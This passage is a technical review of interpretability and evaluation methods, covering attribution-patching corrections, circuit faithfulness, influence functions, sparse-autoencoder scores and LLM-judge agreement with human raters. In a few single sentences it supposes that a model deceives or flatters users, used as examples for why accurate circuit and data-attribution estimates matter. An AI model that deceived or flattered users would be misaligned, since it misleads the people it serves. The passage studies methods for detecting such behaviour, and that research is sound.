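The remedy is to add ½ dᵀHd, computed for the whole network, to the estimate. This requires only one more backward pass, because the program doesn't need to construct H. In the softmax example, the correction is −0.084, which brings the estimate to −0.10. That is six times the uncorrected estimate but still far from the true effect of −4.40, because the softmax's slope and curvature are both tiny at the starting point. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several steps and apply the correction at each. With five steps of −2, the estimate in the example becomes −4.75, about 8% too large. In theory, doubling the number of steps reduces the bound on the remaining error to a quarter.

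The table shows the median error for different kinds of components, as a percentage of the true effect, before and after a one-step correction.

| Component | Models tested | Attribution patching | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4 | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 3 | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 2 | 4–6% | 4–6% |
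| Residual stream | 2 | 42–45% | 14% |

The correction removes 72% to 90% of the error for attention heads. For neurons, where to patch matters more than the correction. Replacing a neuron's value before or after its activation function has the same true effect, but replacing it after leaves one fewer nonlinear step to approximate.

On Pythia-410M, AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to AtP\* because Zhang and Wang had to write their own version of it, and they patched head outputs, whereas its softmax fix is meant for queries and keys.

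Medians also make all these methods look more accurate than they are on the components researchers care about, because most components barely affect the output. Zhang and Wang therefore also measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of effects. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.1-8B, five correction steps reduced this error from 20% to 3.5%. For recalling facts, the same correction reduced it only from 53% to 49%, and in Gemma-2-9B from 61% to 57%. In Pythia-410M, a one-step correction increased the error on indirect object identification from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%.

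The main alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the original and patched activations. With the same compute, it was about as accurate as the stepwise correction, with no significant difference on seven of nine tasks and slightly lower accuracy on the other two. Applying integrated gradients to every head separately would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 2 to 29 GPU-hours for a one-step correction.

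#### A score for unreliable estimates

The same second-order term can serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

R = |½ dᵀHd| / |estimated effect|

which is small when the correction is small relative to the estimate. In the softmax example R is about 5, so the score identifies the estimate as unreliable even though a one-step correction does not repair it.

They tested the score on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M by using it to find estimates that were off by more than 50%. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flags about 1,440 components, including about 520 of the roughly 580 with estimates this inaccurate. A random selection of 1,440 would include only about 230 of them. A randomly chosen inaccurate estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen accurate one 70% of the time. Excluding either the quarter of components with the smallest changes in activation or the quarter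 with the smallest true effects raises this figure above 97%.

Zhang and Wang propose screening every component with attribution patching, flagging the estimates with high scores, and correcting only those. But the score contains the whole one-step correction, so anyone who has computed it exactly can correct every estimate with no extra compute. The score is more useful for choosing which components need several steps or an actual patch.

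#### Does the ranking improve?

The one-step correction hardly changes the overall ranking of components. In GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it. The correction helps near the cut-off researchers use to decide which components to keep. For example, one attention head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated this effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 would have missed it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction raised its estimated effect to 0.404 and its rank to 12th.

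On a second task, completing a range of years with a later year, attribution patching identified 70% of the five GPT-2 heads that exact patching ranks as most important, and the five-step correction identified 83%. For the top 20 heads, attribution patching identified 49% and the five-step correction 54%.

### Learning the error from a few exact patches

Derivatives are not the only source of a correction. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small number of components exactly and use their residuals (true effect minus estimated effect) to correct the others. Their method, Guided-AP, reports the true effect for every component that it has patched, and for the rest

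corrected effect = estimated effect + c

On a single prompt, the residuals of many components have the same sign, so shifting all the estimates by one correction c improves most of them. The researchers patch a small pilot sample, spread evenly over large and small estimates, and take its median residual as c. They use their remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates, where a few very large errors tend to occur.

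Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons in each layer. With 256 exact patches per layer, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% lower average error on three tasks than a strong baseline that used the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimated effects. In two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 11% to 24%. The improvement matters for measuring the sizes of many effects, but less for finding the most important neurons, because both methods already identified nearly all of the top ten.

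The pilot sample has to be representative, because components with large estimates have different errors from the thousands with small ones. When the researchers instead took c from the components with the largest estimates, which they had patched anyway, the error rose in eight of nine settings. In Gemma, it almost doubled on two of the three tasks.

The second version of the method reuses corrections across prompts. When attribution patching underestimates an attention head's effect on one prompt, it often does so on other prompts of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues therefore patched heads on a set of calibration prompts, averaged each head's residuals, and added that average to the head's mean estimate on new prompts, without patching those prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error in the mean effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, relative to uncorrected attribution patching.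 The calibration covered only 13% to 18% of the heads, so a small minority must have caused most of the error.

On indirect object identification in one of the same models, the correction increased the error by 52%, probably again because of the choice of cases. On each calibration prompt, the researchers had patched the heads with the largest estimates, so they mostly saw each head on prompts where its estimate was unusually large. Its residuals on those prompts may not resemble its residuals in general.

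A correction improves a head's mean estimate only if it has the same sign as the head's true mean residual and is less than twice as large. If the true mean residual is 0.10, adding 0.15 halves the error, adding 0.25 increases it by half, and subtracting any amount also increases it. A fixed correction doesn't help when a head's residuals are large but vary in sign, though such a head may well be worth patching on every prompt. Deciding which heads to patch therefore requires knowing the size of their errors, while correcting the estimates without patching also requires knowing the sign.

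Calibration also takes computation, and Zhang and colleagues project that correcting mean effects becomes worthwhile only after 500 to 2,700 prompts, in the settings where it helps at all. With fewer prompts, it is better to use the computation for exact patches.

### Two robot models, two results

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models on a few standard tasks. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the two methods in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as using synonyms, replacing "left" with "right", or deleting the text. They then patched the attention output of whole layers in the part of each model that generates movements, and measured how much this changed the distance between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration.

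In NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the effects estimated by attribution patching and the true effects measured by activation patching had a correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089 and the rank correlation was 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero. A researcher who validated attribution patching on GR00T N1.7 and then used it on π0.5 would have ranked the layers by importance almost arbitrarily.

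In π0.5, the estimated and true effects disagreed most when the instruction contained a reversed direction. At four layers, the estimated effects were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were strongly negative. But Wulff and Cangelosi found that leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation only to 0.25, which was still not statistically significant, and barely changed the ordinary correlation.

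Patching whole layers is a severe test because straight-line estimates are worst for large changes, but GR00T N1.7 was tested the same way. π0.5 processes the instruction and the movements in shared attention layers, while GR00T N1.7 brings in the instruction through separate layers. This may explain their different results, but the two models differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet tested the explanation. Until someone can predict which models behave like π0.5, it is safest to patch some components exactly in each new model, which is how Wulff and Cangelosi discovered the problem.

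### From single components to circuits

Researchers usually collect these effects in order to find a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. A claim that a model deceives users by means of a particular circuit, for example, is a claim about the whole set. The standard test is *faithfulness*. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, meaning that they replace those activations with zeros, averages or values from a contrasting prompt, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, define it as

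faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the contrasting one, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. If m is 3 for the full model, −1 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3/4. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full preference.

Exact patching measures single effects accurately, but early evidence suggested that this might not be enough to find the best circuits. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) found that ranking connections by attribution patching recovered circuits better, on average across tasks, than earlier automated methods that relied on actual patches.

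Mueller and colleagues tested this directly by ranking a model's connections with each method, building circuits of ten sizes from each ranking, and measuring how far faithfulness was from 1 across the sizes. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and scored how well each method separated that circuit's connections from the rest. The table compares exact patching with attribution patching and random rankings.

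| Test | Exact patching | Attribution patching | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects (distance, lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect objects (distance, lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (distance, lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Known circuit (score, higher is better) | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Exact patching performed best only in GPT-2, and on the known circuit it did worse than chance. This may be partly because limited compute forced Mueller and colleagues to run it on fewer prompts. They also suggest that patching connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change at once. Interactions between connections cannot fully explain the results, since a method that considers many connections together was not the best either.

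#### Why effects do not add up

Suppose that either of two attention heads is enough for the model to produce the right answer. Replacing only one head has a true effect of exactly zero, because the other still works, but replacing both destroys the behaviour. If both heads are necessary instead, replacing either one destroys the behaviour, and the two single effects add up to twice the joint effect.

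The opposite patch, which puts original activations into a run on the contrasting prompt, has the reverse limitation. Nanda points out that this patch shows A or B alone is sufficient in the first case, but that restoring just one head does nothing in the second.

For small changes, the formula behind the second-order correction shows what is missing:

joint effect ≈ effect of A + effect of B + d_Aᵀ H_AB d_B

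The last term measures how a change in A alters the effect of a change in B. Measuring A and B separately cannot capture it, however accurate the measurements are. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that such interactions arise for every pair and every larger subset of the patched components. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ possible sets. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes circuit research as having to choose between scoring single components, which ignores interactions, and testing every set, which is impossible in a real model. It proposes a ranking method that takes interactions into account.

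More accurate estimates of single effects still help in practice. On the MIB benchmark, Zhang and Wang's correction with five steps produced better circuits than attribution patching in five of six model-task combinations. They add that the correction does not establish that a circuit is complete or as small as possible.

*FlyHack* (2026) found a large gap between the two methods in ten versions of a neural network that models a fly's visual system. Each version has 604 connections, few enough to test one by one. A set of connections passed if it reproduced the full model's response to at least six of eight clips of moving stripes, with all other connections set to zero. Even when the researchers added connections in order of their true single effects, they needed a median of 320, more than half the network, before the set passed. When they used the order given by attribution patching, they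 needed all 604.

#### When a faithful circuit is the wrong one

Faithfulness is itself a limited test. In a second experiment, *FlyHack* replaced the signals of connections outside the tested set with their averages for the same clip instead of zeros. A search then found a passing set in 16 of 20 cases, with a median size of 4.5 connections. Only three of these sets contained any path from the model's light receptors to its output. The others passed because the averages carried information about the clip.

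Several circuits can also be equally faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce the output perfectly, and A and B tie for the smallest circuit. Patching a single component can distinguish these circuits. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the full model outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only B outputs 0. Single patches are therefore a good test of a proposed circuit, even when they work poorly for assembling one.

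Such a test examines what *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls *completeness*, which is whether a circuit includes every component that the model uses. If a safety researcher found that A was a faithful circuit for some harmful behaviour and disabled only A, the behaviour would remain. The same paper cites evidence that two circuits can share many components and still differ in faithfulness. The improvement from 70% to 83% in finding GPT-2's most important heads is therefore evidence of a closer match to the exact effects of patching single components. A researcher has to ablate the rest of the model to learn whether the resulting circuit is better, and patch components in combination to find any backups.

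## Do influence estimates and sparse-autoencoder scores predict what they stand for?

Attribution patching estimates what the parts of a finished model do. Researchers also use influence functions to estimate which training data gave a model some behaviour, and sparse autoencoders to identify which concepts its activations represent. Retraining provides a reference for influence estimates, but sparse-autoencoder scores have no equivalent because nobody can directly observe the true concepts inside a real language model.

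### The influence formula

Let z be one of N training examples, z′ a test example, and L the loss, which is lower the better the model predicts an example. The estimate is

change in L(z′) without z ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how much the loss on z changes with each parameter. Multiplying it by the inverse of H, the Hessian of the average training loss, gives a shift of the parameters. Taking the dot product of that shift with ∇L(z′) gives the change in the test loss. A positive result means the model would do worse on z′ without z.

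Suppose a model with one parameter θ has to predict ten numbers with a mean of 5, and the loss for each number x is ½(θ − x)². Training sets θ to 5, and H is 1. If one of the numbers is 14, its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing it would lower θ by 0.9. The other nine numbers have a mean of 4, so θ would actually fall by 1. With a thousand numbers, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

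For a neural network with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Gradient similarity, the simplest method, leaves H out. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections, and EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used, builds an approximate H for each layer from smaller matrices. H often has no inverse in a neural network, so most methods also add a small constant λ to its diagonal, a step called damping. The derivation assumes that training has reached the only minimum of the loss, but neural networks have many minima and developers usually stop training before reaching one.

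### The linear datamodeling score

Randomness in training can easily hide the effect of removing a single example, so researchers usually test influence estimates by removing many at once. They draw many random sets of training examples, retrain the model without each set, and record the loss on a test example. The predicted change in loss for a set is the sum of its members' influence estimates. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) is the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes across the sets, usually averaged over many test examples. A score of 1 means the estimates rank the sets correctly, and 0 is chance.

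This trial-level evidence takes a lot of compute to gather. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) compared its estimates with 300 retrained models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for validation by retraining.

### Fragile estimates, or a different question?

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought into machine learning in 2017, work well for simple models such as logistic regression. In 2020, Basu and colleagues found that in neural networks the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining, and called them "fragile" and "erroneous".

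Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining to five sources. Two are errors from the straight-line approximation and the approximate handling of H⁻¹, and both were small. The other three accounted for most of the disagreement and reflect differences in what the two methods measure. First, retraining from scratch may end in a different minimum, while the influence formula describes a small move from the existing parameters. Second, damping keeps that move small. Third, if the original training stopped early, retraining can change the model simply because it trains for longer, regardless of the missing example.

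Bae and colleagues therefore defined another reference, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It starts from the trained model and finds the parameters that minimise

average change in predictions on the training data − ε × loss on the removed example + (λ/2) × squared distance from the old parameters

where ε is the example's weight, 1/N. The model forgets one example while changing as little else as possible. The table shows the rank correlation between influence estimates and three references, for networks that recognise handwritten digits.

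| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each correlation comes from only 20 removed examples, so chance could easily move the low ones by 0.2, but it could not produce the gap between 0.01 and 0.99. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question".

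Many researchers accepted the PBRF as the reference. Grosse and colleagues adopted it as their target for large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) still uses it instead of retraining to evaluate estimates for groups of examples. But one can make any proxy look accurate by choosing a reference that it happens to match, so the PBRF has to be useful in its own right. Bae and colleagues show that it is useful for identifying mislabelled examples. A developer who plans to filter the training data and retrain, however, needs to know the effect of doing that, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting a language model's data.

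### Exact influence along one training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, kept retraining as the reference but removed its randomness by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. Retrained models then differ only because of the missing examples. They computed the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to each example's weight by working backwards through every training step. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, its LDS was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude.

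The comparison somewhat favors MAGIC, since the older methods aim to predict the average over many training runs and the test was of predictions for one specific run. MAGIC also gets worse as more data is removed, because it is a straight-line estimate. On a similar image classifier, Chen and colleagues measured 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5%. Each test example also requires three to five times as much computation as training the model.

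Many of the older methods that follow the course of training are inaccurate partly because they assume plain gradient descent. Developers almost always use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates and carries momentum from step to step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected the formula for AdamW and compared its estimates with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.37–0.48, depending on the learning rate, to 0.73–0.84. For Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. The lowest learning rates gave the best results, because smaller steps make the linear approximation more accurate.

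Most of these language-model results come from short runs of fine-tuning or continued training. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic and applied MAGIC to the whole run. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as it passed backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is indistinguishable from chance with 12 retrained models per seed. Over 100-step windows in a 152-million-parameter model, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99.

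Even those accurate scores applied to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. What did carry over was the kind of text that mattered. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most influential blocks as in the data overall, in every run. They were equally over-represented among the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so their average score was close to zero. Yet when the researchers deleted the worked examples over a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. (The worked examples shared the test's format, which probably explains part of the effect.)

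### Finding the documents behind a behaviour

An alignment researcher who asks where a model learned to flatter users may instead want the documents that contain flattery. *Under the Influence* ran a similar test with grammatical constructions and facts, checking whether influence scores find the training examples that contain them. The researchers removed every sentence with a given construction, or every sentence linked to a given fact, and trained a second model on the rest to confirm that the first had learned the construction or fact from those sentences. The paper reports that the examples with high influence were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact itself.

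Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. When only one document stated each fact, TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents did, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the unusual names in the invented facts.

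Yu and colleagues found a flaw in how the influence methods calculate scores. The usual loss gives a token a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. Once the model has learned a fact, p is close to 1 for the tokens that state it, so they contribute little to the document's score compared with the other tokens. Removing this factor and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. A low score could still be correct if 50 documents state the same fact, because removing one should make little difference. But on a separate benchmark, removing the factor also made the scores up to 4.9 times better at predicting the effects of retraining, so the original scores were poor estimates of those effects too.

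### Noisy estimates and estimates of something else

A proxy can have a correlation of 0.5 with the reference because it is noisy or because it measures something else. Suppose the true effects have a variance of 1 and a noisy proxy adds random error with a variance of 3. Its correlation with the true effects is 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5. Suppose a second proxy perfectly measures a different quantity, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the reference. Averaging four independent readings cuts the noisy proxy's error variance to 0.75 and raises its correlation to 0.76, but repeating the second proxy leaves its correlation at 0.5.

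Comparing a proxy with its reference once per case doesn't show whether they disagree because the proxy is inaccurate or because it estimates something else, but improving the proxy can. Deng and colleagues' correction for AdamW brought the estimates much closer to their reference, so much of the disagreement had been error. In Bae and colleagues' networks, calculating H⁻¹ perfectly would have done little to reduce the disagreement with retraining, because the estimates already matched the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) far better than they matched retraining. The reference can also be noisy. If two retraining runs with different seeds disagree about an example, no proxy can match both, and researchers have to decide whether they care about one model or the average. Someone investigating why a released model flatters users needs the effect on that model. The average is more relevant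 for choosing the next model's training data, and Ilyas and Engstrom propose estimating it by running MAGIC with several seeds.

The measure of accuracy also has to fit the purpose. Chen and colleagues developed two versions of MAGIC that need less compute because they estimate the scores for 500 test examples from 100 backward passes instead of 500. On the image classifier, the first version's overall error across the full table of exact scores was 16%, and the second's was 78%. But the second predicted retraining better, with an LDS of 0.45 against 0.34. A few test examples with very large scores dominate the overall error, while the LDS counts every test example equally.

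### How researchers score sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate these concepts. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each direction d is a candidate concept, and the number z, called a latent, measures how active that concept is. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the latents. The penalty keeps most latents at zero.

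The two cheapest scores follow from this objective. Sparsity is the average number of active latents, and explained variance is the share of the variation in x that the sum reproduces. A third, *loss recovered*, tests whether the language model still works when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

loss recovered = (loss with reconstruction − loss with zeros) / (original loss − loss with zeros)

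If the original loss is 2, and it rises to 10 when zeros replace the activations but only to 2.4 when the reconstruction does, the score is 0.95. That looks excellent even though the reconstruction increases the loss by a fifth, because zeros increase it far more.

To produce an automated explanation score, a language model reads texts that strongly activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict which of a new set of texts activate the latent. The score is the fraction of these texts it classifies correctly. If half of the new texts activate the latent, random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

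### What the scores miss

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, several of them closer to practical use. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably come with better results on the other measures. One design, Matryoshka, reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the leading designs but scored best on five of the eight measures. Larger dictionaries generally improved both reconstruction and automated explanation scores, but they worsened a known defect in which a latent misses some of the inputs it should respond to. For example, a latent for words that start with S may respond to 95% of them and ignore an arbitrary 5%, and a deception latent with similar gaps would be unreliable for detecting deception.

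Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. All four sparse autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. Reconstruction error is precise, and it was the steadiest score in a later audit by Chanin (2026), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, but a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features.

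Korznikov and colleagues then used a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. The restricted versions explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the ordinary ones, and had an automated explanation score of 0.88, against 0.90. However, the restriction was loose. It lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With completely fixed directions, explained variance dropped to 58%, and the score on a test of whether editing latents changes one fact without disturbing others fell from about 0.73 to 0.6. The only score that hardly changed was for *sparse probing*, which tests how well one or a few latents identify a labelled concept. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will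 match almost any concept by chance.

The more practical measures have problems too. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, tested three of them on artificial data with known features. Sparse probing tracked true quality fairly well. Spurious correlation removal, which measures whether deleting latents can remove a bias from a classifier, ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 latents deleted instead of the usual 10, better autoencoders tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.64. Targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether deleting the latents for one class leaves other classes intact, had almost no correlation with how closely an autoencoder's directions matched the true ones. Matryoshka's good results in SAEBench rest partly on these last two measures, so they are weaker evidence against reconstruction scores than they first appeared.

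Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other scores, the best variant was different for each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have chosen among them more or less at random.

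The most direct evidence comes from comparisons with simpler methods on actual tasks. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders did worse than plain logistic regression, even with scarce data or noisy labels. Chanin also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders steered a model's behaviour less well than a prompt did. A Google DeepMind team reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related detection task. These comparisons need labelled examples of the concept, so researchers can't run them when they don't yet know which concepts to look for, which is when sparse autoencoders are most attractive.

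## How well do LLM judges reproduce human ratings?

LLM judges are easier to check than sparse autoencoders because people can rate the same outputs the judges do. The common claim that judges reach "over 80% agreement" with people comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Later work has tested many more judges, but mostly on rating whether an answer is helpful or correct. Studies that check judges on harmful or misaligned behaviour are smaller.

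### How a judge works

A judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with a user's question, one or more answers, and instructions for assessing them. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In *single-answer grading*, it scores one answer, often using a rubric that lists criteria or describes what each score means.

Pairwise comparison detects small differences better than grading does, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six chatbots to 1,770 for 60. Grading needs only one judgment per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warn that scores are more likely than pairwise verdicts to shift when researchers change the judge model.

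Researchers can also show the judge a reference solution. In 20 trials with maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14, including on some questions it could solve when asked separately. It failed in 6 trials when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and in 3 when the prompt included a solution it had written beforehand.

### Where "over 80%" comes from

Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six chatbots to MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers in pairs, which produced about 3,000 votes. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

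Both figures leave out ties. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts also counted as ties. Removing all ties left 859 of 1,343 votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Allowing ties as a third verdict also lowers chance agreement from about a half to about a third. Corrected for chance, GPT-4's agreement with people (kappa) is therefore about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

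Either way, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as another person did. But without ties, agreement was about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs of chatbots and close to 100% for the most unequal, so a developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot should expect something nearer 70%.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models from nine providers, from GPT-4o to the leading models of early 2026. They made about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs on three benchmarks:

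- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that people had labelled as a win for either answer or a tie
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs labelled by which answer is objectively correct
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer

The judges ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or limited to keep the comparison fair, so some of them might do better in normal use.

On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this difference "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and a raw agreement of 84.9%.

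Chance alone cannot explain such a large gap. With two equally common labels, a raw agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.70, and with three it gives 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 0.69, which would happen only if about four fifths of the labels were the same.

A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different cases. Norman and colleagues define raw agreement so that it excludes comparisons people called ties, but their kappa seems to include them. If so, and if the three labels are about equally common, the raw agreement that matches a kappa of 0.511 is

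1/3 + 2/3 × 0.511 = 0.67

which is almost the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

The other two benchmarks have no tie label, so they can serve as a check. When two labels are equally common, kappa is 2 × agreement − 1, so the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the rate of disagreement. The table compares this expected gap with the one Norman and colleagues report, averaged over the 21 judges.

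| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Gap expected from chance | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

Chance explains nearly all of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but less than half of it on MT-Bench, where most of the rest probably comes from the ties. The 39 points therefore do not measure how much raw agreement generally overstates a judge's skill.

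On MT-Bench, even the best judges of 2026 seem to disagree with human raters on about a third of comparisons when ties count. But people disagree with each other about as often, which limits how high any judge can score. This may be why GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4 have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.45 and 0.46), even though their kappas on JudgeBench are 0.31 and 0.61.

#### Different benchmarks, different rankings

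Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper's abstract gives the largest change in rank as 14 places, but its full table of kappas gives 15.) MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th on MT-Bench to 5th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all three benchmarks.

Some of this movement is noise, since judges with adjacent ranks on MT-Bench differ in kappa by only 0.006 on average, while each kappa has a sampling error of about 0.014. But the benchmarks also test different abilities. Llama 3.3 70B predicts people's preferences about as well as most of the other judges, yet it identifies the correct answer in only 66% of JudgeBench pairs, where guessing would achieve 50%. High agreement with people's preferences is therefore weak evidence that a judge can identify correct answers.

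#### Order, repeatability and length

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, which favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts.

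Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-largest position bias (0.125) and the second-highest reliability (0.988). Repeatability does not rule out bias, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

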